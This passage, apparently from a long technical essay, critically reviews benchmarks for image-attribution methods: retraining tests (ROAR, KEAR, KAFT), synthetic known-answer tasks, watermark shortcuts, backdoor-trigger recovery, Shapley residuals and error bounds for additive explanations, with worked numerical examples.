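Cai and colleagues state a theorem that such a feature always becomes more informative about the class in which it survives. That holds in this example, where the mutual information between mirrors and bicycles rises from 0.04 to 0.15 bits. But the proof relies on an approximation that can fail. If there are three classes, and mirrors appear in 96 photographs of motorbikes and 5 of bicycles, the mutual information falls from 0.16 to 0.03 bits, because after the removal a mirror no longer helps to rule out bicycles.

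Negative scores can also appear on the object itself. If a wheel raises the logit for "bicycle" by 1 but raises the logit for the only other class, "motorbike", by 2, the probability of "bicycle" falls. A method that explains the probability then correctly gives the wheel a negative score, and ROAR leaves the wheel in the image.

The sign issue can explain only part of the gain in the original ROAR results. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two variants that beat random removal, never produce negative scores. But when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores without averaging, the basic methods became only slightly better than random. They noticed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels all over the image. Given the results for random rectangles, the shape of the removed area is a plausible reason for the rest of the gain.

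### Keeping the top pixels instead

One way round the sign issue is to remove pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scored pixels and remove the rest, so that high accuracy is good. They describe three versions:

- **KEAR** (keep and retrain) trains a new network from scratch on the altered images.
- **KAFT** (keep and fine-tune) starts from the original network and continues its training on altered copies of a fifth of the training images.
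- **KAFT-C** does this with a tenth of the images and updates only the classification head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits.

They compared these tests with ROAR on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, with 90% of the pixels removed. The table, from the paper's extended version, gives accuracies in percent:

| Dataset and test | Better if | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
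|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | Lower | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | Higher | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10, KAFT | Higher | 42.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10, KAFT-C | Higher | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| STL-10, ROAR | Lower | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10, KEAR | Higher | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| STL-10, KAFT | Higher | 33.9 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 42.6 |
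| STL-10, KAFT-C | Higher | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient all do worse than random under ROAR, as in 2018. In every version that keeps the top pixels, Integrated Gradients ranks first, SmoothGrad second and the plain gradient third. The same holds on handwritten digits, where Integrated Gradients scores 96.5% under KAFT-C and random removal scores 32.9%.

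Cai and colleagues treat this order as a sign that the tests work, because they expected it from theory. This reasoning is partly circular, because they fill the removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. This match favours Integrated Gradients even on a linear model, as it does in deletion tests.

SmoothGrad's results on CIFAR-10 are another reason not to take a high KEAR accuracy as proof that the top-ranked pixels are special. Networks retrained on only the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels (ROAR) reach 84.2%, and those retrained on only the highest-ranked tenth (KEAR) reach 83.5%. Both are about 20 points above the accuracy with a random tenth. The sign issue could explain this, because the lowest-ranked pixels include those with large negative scores. The shape of the mask could also explain it, since the mask still leaks information when the top pixels are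 kept, and in KEAR the leak raises the map's score. Song and colleagues describe the usual procedure as explaining the class that the original network predicted, so the mask may also encode that prediction.

Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top pixels and found that it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seemed to separate them better only because the comparison mixed maps with and without negative scores. Their own table partly supports this. KEAR separates the three methods by about 11 points on both datasets, while ROAR separates them by 10 points on one and 5 on the other.

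KAFT-C is much cheaper. Using a tenth of the images for a tenth of the training passes reduces the work 100-fold, which is the speed-up that Cai and colleagues report. The settings they list imply a reduction of about 80-fold on CIFAR-10 and 300-fold on STL-10, counted in images processed. The saving made it practical to test ImageNet classifiers. For these they combined KAFT-C with its opposite, which removes the pixels with the largest scores of either sign and then tunes the head. The area between the two accuracy curves is the map's score, and higher is better:

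| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient times input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients does well on the ResNet but hardly beats random removal on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Too much of the straight path may lie where the output is saturated, or interacting features may cancel. They illustrate the second with the function (x₁ − x₂)². At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero. They argue that smoothing recovers the missing importance by averaging over other paths, but it can't do so in this example. The output is the same at both ends and the two inputs are interchangeable, so any complete method that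 treats them alike must give both zero. Smoothed Integrated Gradients may still be the better method on the transformer, but the example doesn't explain why, and smoother masks could account for some of its lead.

### Shifting the image instead of erasing pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to erasing pixels because each pixel is either erased completely or left unchanged. Suppose two images of different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One map scores these pixels 1, 2 and 0, and another scores them 2, 1 and 0. ROAR can't distinguish the maps, because a new network can separate the images until both of the first two pixels are erased.

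GOAR treats the attribution map as a direction and subtracts a multiple of it from the image. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, then adds a little noise and removes it to bring the image closer to a plausible one. The tester retrains the classifier on these images and counts every test image it gets wrong at any strength of subtraction. Park and colleagues report good agreement with known answers on simple models. But it isn't obvious that a tester should subtract attribution scores from pixel values, because a score measures a contribution to the output rather than an amount of colour. The diffusion model may also restore some of the evidence, as inpainting did with the huskies' snow.

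### Whose evidence does the accuracy measure?

The most serious objection to retraining is that it measures what information the data contain, not what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well.

That answer fails if the original network relied on the weaker of two cues. Suppose half of the patients in a set of X-rays have a disease. A network could detect it from the lungs with 95% accuracy, or from the hospital's watermark with 80%. The original classifier uses only the watermark. A faithful map ranks the watermark first, and an unfaithful one ranks the lungs first. If the masks leak nothing, the tests give these accuracies:

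| Test | Faithful map | Unfaithful map | Map with the better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 95% | 80% | Unfaithful |
| KEAR | 80% | 95% | Unfaithful |
| KAFT-C, if the frozen layers detect only the watermark | 80% | 50% | Faithful |
| KAFT-C, if the frozen layers also detect signs of disease in the lungs | 80% | Up to 95% | Probably unfaithful |

ROAR and KEAR both favour the map that would mislead the hospital. Cai and colleagues argue that KAFT-C stays closer to the original model because it freezes everything except the last layer. The third row supports them, since a new head can't use evidence that the frozen layers don't extract. But the original head may give no weight to a feature that the frozen layers compute, and tuning can change that weight. KAFT-C therefore tests whether a map finds evidence that the frozen layers can represent. This is closer than KEAR comes to testing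 whether the map finds evidence that the original model uses, but it isn't the same test.

Freezing more of the network also brings back some of the trouble with unfamiliar images. On STL-10, the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest give 72.0% accuracy under KEAR but only 36.3% under KAFT-C. The gap probably arises partly because KEAR uses evidence that the original layers never extracted, and partly because KAFT-C's frozen layers respond badly to images with nine-tenths of their pixels missing. The two figures don't show how much each contributes.

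A tester can at least check how much the head has changed by comparing the tuned network's predictions on intact images with the original's. In the X-ray example, a head that had switched from the watermark to the lungs would agree with the original on only about 77% of the images, if errors from the two cues are independent. Low agreement would be a reason not to apply the result to the original classifier.

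## Testing on models whose answer is known

In the X-ray example, we could say which map was better because we had specified that the classifier uses only the watermark. Researchers can set up a similar test with real networks by planting a feature in the images and checking whether its pixels receive high scores. But planting a feature only establishes which pixels carry information about the class. The network may ignore some of those pixels or use others that carry no such information, and much of the disagreement over these tests comes from this difference between the informative pixels and the ones the network uses.

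### Randomising the weights

The weakest test needs no planted feature. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the maps. They also tried networks trained on shuffled labels. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains the trained network should change when the weights are randomized. Several methods failed, producing much the same map for the trained and randomized networks.

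Passing shows that a map depends on the weights in some way but, as with Ra-NEM, not that the map is right. A method that always ranked the pixels in the exact reverse of the correct order would pass whenever a perfect method passed, because its rankings would change whenever the correct ones did, and by the same amount.

A method can also fail the randomization test when its attributions are correct. For example, a linear classifier might be given an image of a white digit on a black background, with the background covering 80% of the image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients correctly gives the black pixels a score of zero, so replacing the classifier's coefficients with random ones changes only the scores on the digit. The maps from before and after the change agree on 80% of the pixels and both look like a digit, although each is correct for its own classifier.

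Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that randomising the weights changes the function, so a mismatch could come from the altered network instead of the method. This objection would matter if the randomisation test graded a map by how well it fits a different network, as ROAR does. But in this test each map explains its own network, and the tester only checks whether the two maps differ.

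### Pixels that cancel noise

A stricter test needs a list of the pixels that deserve credit, but researchers disagree about which pixels those are. The hardest cases are suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the class but help a model cancel noise in other features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise.

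To put numbers on their two-variable example, let s be 1 if the photograph shows a bicycle and 0 if not, and let d be 1 in sunshine and 0 under cloud. The two variables are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Pixel 1 is on the object, so its brightness is x₁ = s + d. Pixel 2 is on the background, so x₂ = d. The classifier f = x₁ − x₂ always equals s. A classifier using only pixel 2 could do no better than guessing, and one using only pixel 1 could be right at most 75% of the time, because x₁ = 1 can mean a bicycle under cloud or sunshine without a bicycle.

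| Method | Bicycle in sunshine: pixel 1, pixel 2 | Bicycle under cloud: pixel 1, pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, interventional | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Pattern method | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Under cloud, the interventional Shapley value gives all the credit to the background, pixel 2. This can make sense, although it looks absurd, because pixel 1 has exactly its average brightness, and only the dark background shows that the brightness came from a bicycle and not from the sun. The conditional value also gives pixel 2 some credit, so being true to the data doesn't stop suppressors from getting credit.

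The pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for linear models, does remove them. It scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, divided by the variance of that output. Since f equals s and pixel 2 is independent of s, pixel 2 scores zero.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, think zero is the right answer. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, or if the experimenter built in such an association. People use maps to look for signs of disease or to check whether a model relies on shortcuts, and a highlighted suppressor could lead them to a false discovery or make them distrust a sound model. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a model that uses race only to remove its influence on predicted reoffending. A map that highlighted race would look like evidence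 of discrimination.

The causal argument of Janzing and colleagues implies that pixel 2 should get a nonzero score, because changing it changes the output. The pattern method can also give credit to a pixel that the classifier ignores. If a third, ignored pixel always equals s, its covariance with the output is as high as that of pixel 1, so it also gets a score of 1. The scores for pixels 2 and 3 would both mislead a user who wants to know what the classifier uses. Suppressors therefore deserve credit when the goal is to judge faithfulness, but it is a mistake to read that credit as a sign that the background is related to the class.

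Gjølbye and colleagues' PatternLocal extends the pattern method to non-linear models. It takes the coefficients of a local surrogate such as LIME, applies them to training images near the one it explains, and scores each feature by its covariance with the result. They prove that a suppressor gets a score of zero in a three-feature example, whatever the width of the local kernel. But the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset. A very narrow kernel selects inputs that vary about equally in every direction, so the scores become proportional to the surrogate's coefficients and the suppressor again gets a nonzero score.

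### Shapes on a noisy background

*XAI-TRIS* is a set of image tasks with known answers. Clark and colleagues placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on 64-by-64-pixel backgrounds and made 40,000 images for each task and background. In the linear task, images in one class have a T at the top left, and images in the other have an L at the bottom right. Another version multiplies the shape and background together, and another task moves and rotates the shapes.

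In the exclusive-or task, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. The image belongs to one class if both shapes are brighter or both are darker, and to the other class if they differ. Each shape is equally likely to be bright in either class, so neither shape alone is informative about the class. The networks classified at least 99.9% of these images correctly, so they must have used both shapes.

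No single pixel in this task is associated with the class, so the shapes count as important only because the experimenters built the association in. Likewise, the background pixel in our bicycle example is useless alone but informative together with pixel 1. The background pixel is a suppressor and the shapes are true features because of how the data were generated, which someone working with ordinary photographs usually doesn't know.

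The backgrounds were independent noise for each pixel, smoothed noise, or photographs. Smoothing gives neighbouring pixels nearly the same noise, so a classifier can use the surroundings of a shape to cancel the noise on it. The accuracies suggest that this happened. In the linear task, a linear classifier reached 90% with unsmoothed noise when the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the mixture, and 100% with smoothed noise when the weight was only 0.02. If the classifier did use the surroundings, a map that correctly highlights them gets a lower score for doing so.

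Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on three kinds of classifier, measuring how much of the total score fell on the shapes and how far the scores would have to move to match them. No method was best throughout, and most did worse when the background was smoothed noise. On those backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which is an edge detector, beat nearly all of the methods on the exclusive-or task and on the moving shapes. They caution that the moving shapes stood out more than objects usually do, because they had raised the contrast until the classifiers could solve the task.

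PatternLocal did better than the other attribution methods on both of these tasks, but on moving shapes over smoothed noise it matched the edge filters or did worse. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested the methods on brain scans with artificial lesions. The lesions had softer outlines, and the edge filters missed them in the published examples. The researchers tuned every method's settings on separate images to match the planted answers, which a user who doesn't know the answer can't do.

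### Informative or merely bright

The study in *Feature salience* compares networks that have learned different things about the same watermark. Clark and colleagues used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second it appeared on half of each, and a third had none. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each kind of set and measured the AUROC, the chance that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat:

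| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that these networks had learned the watermark as a shortcut. Their maps should therefore assign it more importance than those of the networks in the second row. To check this, the team divided the average absolute score of the watermark pixels by the average over the whole image. They did so for Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation.

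The ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or been trained with it equally often in both classes explained only 2% to 3%. The shortcut networks did give slightly higher ratios, but the difference was too small to detect by looking at one map.

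Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow salience (brightness and contrast in the test image) and depend little on what the network has learned. Some of the evidence is also consistent with a weaker conclusion. The networks trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so the watermark did affect them, and a map that highlights it may be right. The networks in the second row may have used watermark pixels to cancel the watermark's effect.

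Absolute values could also hide a real difference between networks. If two groups of watermark pixels contribute +0.2 and −0.2 in one network and +0.3 and −0.1 in another, the absolute scores add up to 0.4 in both. The signed scores add up to the watermark's net effect, which is 0 in the first network and 0.2 in the second.

The team repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 meant white. The watermarked area then got lower scores than the same area without the watermark under Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and in two of the three training conditions under Integrated Gradients. Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients have the same problem here as with the black tyre, because their zero baseline is now white and a pale watermark hardly differs from it.

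A second experiment altered the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Except for deconvolution, the methods tested again gave lightness a larger share of the score in brighter test images, whether or not the network had learned lightness as a cue. Deconvolution gave lightness more credit in altered images only when the network had learned that cue, which is what a user would want.

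### A pixel added after training

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the *GLIME* team) suspect that explanations work backwards from the prediction, which they call explanatory inversion. In their image experiment, a convolutional network learned to tell circles from squares. At test time, the researchers added a bright pixel in the top-left corner of every square, and several explanation methods highlighted that pixel in the paper's examples.

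Their inversion score combines two quantities. R is the correlation between the change in a feature's score and the change in the output when they alter that feature. F is the average effect of masking a feature, weighted by the features' scores. Then

$$\text{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}$$

where 0 is best and 1 is worst. On the circles and squares they found:

| Method | Ordinary images | Images with the added pixel |
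|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 0.58 |

These numbers don't establish inversion, because a correct explanation can score badly. Suppose a linear model has ten features that each add 0.1 to an output of 1, and the explanation gives each feature its true score of 0.1. Altering a feature changes its score and the output by the same amount, so R is 1. Masking any feature lowers the output by 0.1, so F is 0.1. The inversion score is then 0.95, almost the worst possible. The paper is also inconsistent about R, since one definition treats a high value as a sign of less inversion and the formula treats it as a sign of more.

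The added pixel is a better idea than the score. Tan and colleagues say it does not affect the predictions, because the network never saw it in training. However, nothing in training taught the network to ignore it either, as with the cats and dogs. A further check is needed, comparing the network's predictions with and without the pixel, which would show whether a map that highlights it is wrong.

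### Recovering a backdoor trigger

Training the network to rely on a known feature gives a firmer answer. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger pattern to some of the training images and relabels them with a target class, so that the network learns to predict that class whenever the trigger is present. Yang and colleagues attacked a network this way on CIFAR-10. It assigned practically every image with the trigger to the target class, while an ordinary network did so for 0.8% of them. On clean images, the attacked network's accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary network.

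Their benchmark, BackX, then works like this:

1. Add the trigger to a test image and compute a map for the target class.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixels with those from the clean copy of the same image.
3. Record how often the network still predicts the target class, and what share of the trigger the replaced pixels cover.
4. Compare how far the target class's logit falls with how far the true class's logit recovers.

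The last step guards against maps that lower the target class's score only by disrupting the network, without restoring the true class. Because the replacement pixels come from the same photograph, the test needs no grey patches. However, the half-restored images contain trigger fragments that may not have appeared in the training data, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some shift in the inputs remains.

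Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and path integral methods did best on traffic signs. Path integral methods were also more consistent across datasets. Methods based on coarse activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, generally did worse. Yang and colleagues left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which they consider unreliable and slow. They also used the benchmark itself to choose settings for each family, such as whether to take absolute values, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the methods work.

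Two results suggest that salience isn't a complete explanation. Making the trigger more visible didn't help the methods find it, and on the two datasets of small images, path integrals and gradient methods also located triggers too faint for a person to see.

### Finding faults in practice

Casper and colleagues got much worse results from a similar experiment in 2023. They ran 16 methods on a network with planted triggers and measured the total absolute difference between each map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only one, a simple method that Zeiler and Fergus had published a decade earlier, consistently beat a map of all zeros.

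The blank map is harder to beat than it sounds. If the trigger covers 100 of 10,000 pixels, the blank map's error is 100. A map that gives 1 to every trigger pixel and 0.02 to every other pixel has an error of 198, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. Casper grants that a map can have a larger error than the blank one and still be informative. He also notes that a map could beat the blank one by highlighting a single trigger pixel and nothing else.

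Casper's broader argument, which doesn't depend on the measure, is that users can only make maps for images they already have, and they could learn which parts of those images matter by looking at how the model handles them. BackX illustrates the problem, because it gives each method a picture that already contains the trigger. A defender without such a picture can't make the map that would reveal the trigger. Casper knew of one case in which attribution had taught people something new about a model. Scores on individual words helped them write text that fooled a language classifier, but doing so took a lot of human work.

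The best evidence in favor of attribution maps comes from a flaw that nobody planted. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that turned out to be unevenly distributed between the classes. Clark and colleagues' experiment weakens this as proof of the method, since it showed that the same method also highlights watermarks that carry no information about the class. But the map still drew attention to a real flaw in the data, which suggests using maps to decide what to investigate and then testing the suspicion by other means.

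Attribution is better suited to shortcuts like this watermark than to backdoors, because the shortcuts appear in ordinary test images. Even for shortcuts, there are theoretical limits to what separate scores can guarantee about a model's reliance on a spurious feature.

### Planted features and natural ones

A common objection to all these tests is that planted features are too simple. A trigger or a T-shaped block is compact and looks much the same in every image, while the evidence for a disease may be a faint texture spread over both lungs and mixed with healthy tissue. This is mainly a reason to doubt good results, since a high score on one planted feature may not carry over to another. Edge filters, for example, did well on sharp-edged blocks but missed soft lesions. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks whose informative features blend into the background.

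Poor results are harder to dismiss, because there is little reason to expect a method that misses an obvious planted feature to find a subtle one. But this reasoning holds only if the answer key is right. A method can also do badly because the key omits pixels the network really uses, or because the measure penalizes faint attribution scores elsewhere in the image.

A hospital worried about watermarks can avoid some of these problems by planting them in training images. It could train one network on X-rays where the watermark is correlated with the disease, and another on X-rays where it appears equally often for healthy and sick patients. It could then add and remove the watermark on test images to confirm that only the first network's output depends on it. If the two networks' maps look alike, the method can't distinguish a network that relies on the watermark from one that doesn't. If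 the maps differ, the hospital has evidence that the method can detect reliance on this watermark, but not that it would detect reliance on a faint texture in the lungs.

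## What separate scores cannot tell about the model

A method could pass every test with planted features and still leave a user unable to answer simple questions about the classifier. Suppose the scores for a photo of a bicycle are exactly right, with no sampling error and no dispute about the baseline. With only one number per region, the user still can't tell whether the classifier would recognise the bicycle if a parked car hid the front wheel.

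### Three classifiers with one map

The classifier in the bicycle example adds 0.6 only when both wheels are visible. We can compare it with a second classifier, which adds 0.3 for each visible wheel, and a third, which adds 0.6 when one or both wheels are visible. All three add 0.2 whenever the frame is visible.

| Regions kept | Both wheels needed | Wheels add separately | Either wheel enough |
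|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One wheel | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Frame | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both wheels | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One wheel and frame | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each of the three classifiers outputs 0.9 for the whole photograph and has Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. In the third, a wheel contributes 0.6 if it is added before the other wheel and 0 if it is added after, which again averages 0.3. But hiding wheel A lowers the first classifier's output to 0.3, so it no longer recognises the bicycle. The second's output falls to 0.6, and the third's stays at 0.9.

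Other cases give the same scores. Let t be the amount that a wheel adds when the other wheel is missing. The second wheel then adds 0.6 − t, so the average is 0.3 for any t, and hiding wheel A leaves an output of 0.3 + t. Because the output is a probability, t can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, which puts the output without wheel A anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0. At the upper end, hiding a wheel with a score of 0.3 raises the classifier's output.

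A value function for d regions consists of 2^d numbers, but the output on the baseline and the d scores give only d + 1 equations for them. With 20 regions, that is 21 equations for 1,048,576 numbers.

Other methods can also fail to distinguish these classifiers. If the output varies smoothly as 0.1 + 0.6ab + 0.2c for the first classifier and 0.1 + 0.6(a + b − ab) + 0.2c for the third, Integrated Gradients gives each wheel 0.3 in both. With only three regions, LIME with its default kernel does distinguish them, giving each wheel 0.46 in the first classifier, 0.30 in the second and 0.14 in the third. But if the wheels are 2 of 60 superpixels, the scores are about 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29, and sampling noise could easily hide the difference.

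Erasing one region at a time gives each wheel a score of 0.6 in the first classifier, 0.3 in the second and 0 in the third. These scores answer the question about the parked car exactly, but they are complete only in the second classifier. They can also miss the joint effect of two regions. In the third classifier both wheels score 0, although erasing them together lowers the output by 0.6.

### Shapley residuals

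A user who has only the scores can't tell which of the three classifiers produced them, but a program that has computed v for every set can add a warning, such as the errors of the fitted surrogate model. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes another warning that applies to each region separately.

Their method builds on *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017), which represents the sets of regions as the corners of a cube. Each edge adds one region to a set, and the resulting change in v is that region's contribution. With three regions, there are eight corners and twelve edges. If the classifier is additive, v changes by the same amount along all four edges that add wheel A.

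Stern and Tettenhorst subtract v's value on the baseline from v and split the difference into one component per region. Ideally, wheel A's component v_A would change by A's contribution whenever A is added and stay the same when any other region is added. No function on the corners can do this unless A contributes the same amount whichever regions are already present, so they choose the function with the smallest squared error over all twelve edges. The components add up to the difference they split, and the value of v_A on the whole picture is A's Shapley value.

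The Shapley residual is the part that the component can't match. Write ∇v for the list of changes in v along all the edges, and ∇_A v for the same list with every edge that doesn't add A set to zero. Then

$$r_A = \nabla_A v - \nabla v_A$$

For the classifier that needs both wheels, the component v_A is 0.15 with wheel A alone, −0.15 with wheel B alone and 0.3 with both. The frame makes no difference to it. This gives the following residuals:

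| Step | Ideal change | Change in v_A | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A, B absent | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Add A, B present | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Add B, A absent | 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Add B, A present | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

Each step occurs twice, once with the frame and once without. For wheel A, the norm of the eight residuals (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 0.42. The norm is also 0.42 for wheel B, and it is zero for the frame. When the wheels contribute separately, every residual is zero.

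When either wheel is enough, the residuals are the same numbers with opposite signs, so the norm is again 0.42. The user can see from the norm that 0.3 is not a fixed contribution, but not whether the wheel is necessary. The signs do show this, but twelve signed numbers for each region are hard to read even in this small example.

The residuals of several regions can be added. The residuals of the two wheels cancel on every edge, so the pair has a residual of zero. As Kumar and colleagues prove, this means that the pair contributes the same amount whatever else is visible, so the wheels interact only with each other.

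A residual is most useful when the score is near zero. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied, using the light level and the hour. For one reading, learning the light level before the hour raised the expected prediction by 0.16, but learning it after the hour lowered the prediction by 0.24. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.04, so light looks unimportant even though it changed the prediction substantially in both orders.

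According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners often average the absolute scores over a dataset and drop the features with the smallest averages. Using absolute values prevents a positive score on one image from cancelling a negative one on another, but it can't undo the cancellation inside each score.

The meaning of a residual depends on the value function. A feature that doesn't interact with the others in the model has a residual of zero with interventional values, but correlations in the data can also produce residuals with conditional values. The classifier f = x₁ has no interactions, but if its two pixels are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, each pixel has a conditional residual with a norm of 0.25. Either pixel determines the other, so the value function has the same form as it does for the classifier for which either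 wheel is enough.

Computing residuals requires computing v for every set, and Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features. A photograph divided into 30 superpixels would need more than a billion queries. They also say that nobody has studied whether residuals help people make better decisions, and warn that users may misread them just as they misread Shapley values.

### How large the error can get

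Residuals measure the loss for one classifier and one image. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, ask how bad it can be for the best possible scores. Their paper is about networks that make predictions by adding up separate terms, but the argument applies to any additive explanation of a single prediction. If α_i is the score of feature i and x_S is the image with everything outside S set to zero, the insertion error on S is

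$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Bigl|\,f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i\,\Bigr|$$

They add this up over all 2^d sets. A function that outputs 1 only when every feature is present doesn't cause much trouble, because giving every feature a score of zero is wrong only on the full set. They therefore use a polynomial with two terms. It divides the features into three groups of equal size, S₁, S₂ and S₃:

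$$p(x) = \prod_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} x_i \;+\; \prod_{i \in S_2 \cup S_3} x_i$$

With one feature in each group, we can read this as another bicycle classifier. Its output rises by 1 if wheel A and the frame are both visible, and by another 1 if wheel B and the frame are both visible.

Finding the scores with the lowest total error is a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Give each set S an allowance β_S that must be at least as large as its error, and minimise the sum of the allowances:

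$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \sum_S \beta_S \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\beta_S \le p(x_S) - \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i \le \beta_S$$

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which yields lower bounds. Here we choose a weight w_S between −1 and 1 for every set, so that for each feature the weights of the sets containing it add up to zero. The scores then drop out of the weighted sum of the errors, and no choice of scores can have a total error below

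$$\sum_S w_S\,p(x_S)$$

In the three-region version, the whole picture gets a weight of 1, the frame alone and the two wheels together get −1 each, and every other set gets 0. Each region is in the whole picture and in exactly one of the other two sets, so its weights cancel. The whole picture has an output of 2 and the other two sets have outputs of 0, so the total error is at least 2. Giving the frame a score of 1 and each wheel a score of 0 makes the total error exactly 2, so the bound can't be improved.

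The theorem establishes that any valid choice of weights gives a lower bound, but not how the bound grows with the number of features. To estimate this growth, You et al. solved the program numerically for 2 to 20 features, fitted an exponential curve to the results, and conjectured that the growth is exponential. The fit for this polynomial has a relative error of 0.188, so the curve is only a rough guide.

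The total error under the best scores grows exponentially with d, but the average error per set shrinks towards zero because the number of sets, 2^d, grows faster. Suppose all scores are zero. The first term of p is 1 only on sets that contain all of S₁ and S₂, and there are 2^(d/3) of those, because only the features in S₃ can vary. The second term is 1 on the same number of sets, so the total error is 2·2^(d/3). With 12 features, this is 32 across 4,096 sets, an average of less than 0.01. The best scores do at least as well as all-zero scores, so their average error is no larger.

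Nobody would want an explanation with every score at zero, however. It does well only because p is zero on nearly every set. Complete scores can't take this way out, since they have to add up to 2. Each feature is in half of the sets, so the complete scores predict an output of 1 on average. The true average is 2·2^(d/3)/2^d, which is tiny. The average error is therefore at least

$$1 - 2 \cdot 2^{-2d/3}$$

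With 12 features, this is 0.99. For Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, the total error on this polynomial grows about as fast as 2^d, which we can show without the conjecture. In the three-region version, the Shapley values are 0.5 for each wheel and 1 for the frame. Their total error is 4, the same as if all the scores were zero.

You and colleagues also define a deletion error, which compares the drop in output when the features in S are removed with the sum of those features' scores. The simpler function, which needs every feature, is already hard to explain with separate scores, because removing any one feature reduces the output to zero. Their fitted curve gives a total error of about 185,000 for 20 features, or 0.18 per set. Giving each feature a score of 0.1 achieves about this, but those scores add up to 2, which is twice the function's output. Complete scores have an average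 error of about 0.5, since they predict that removing a random half of the features halves the output, when it actually reduces it to zero.

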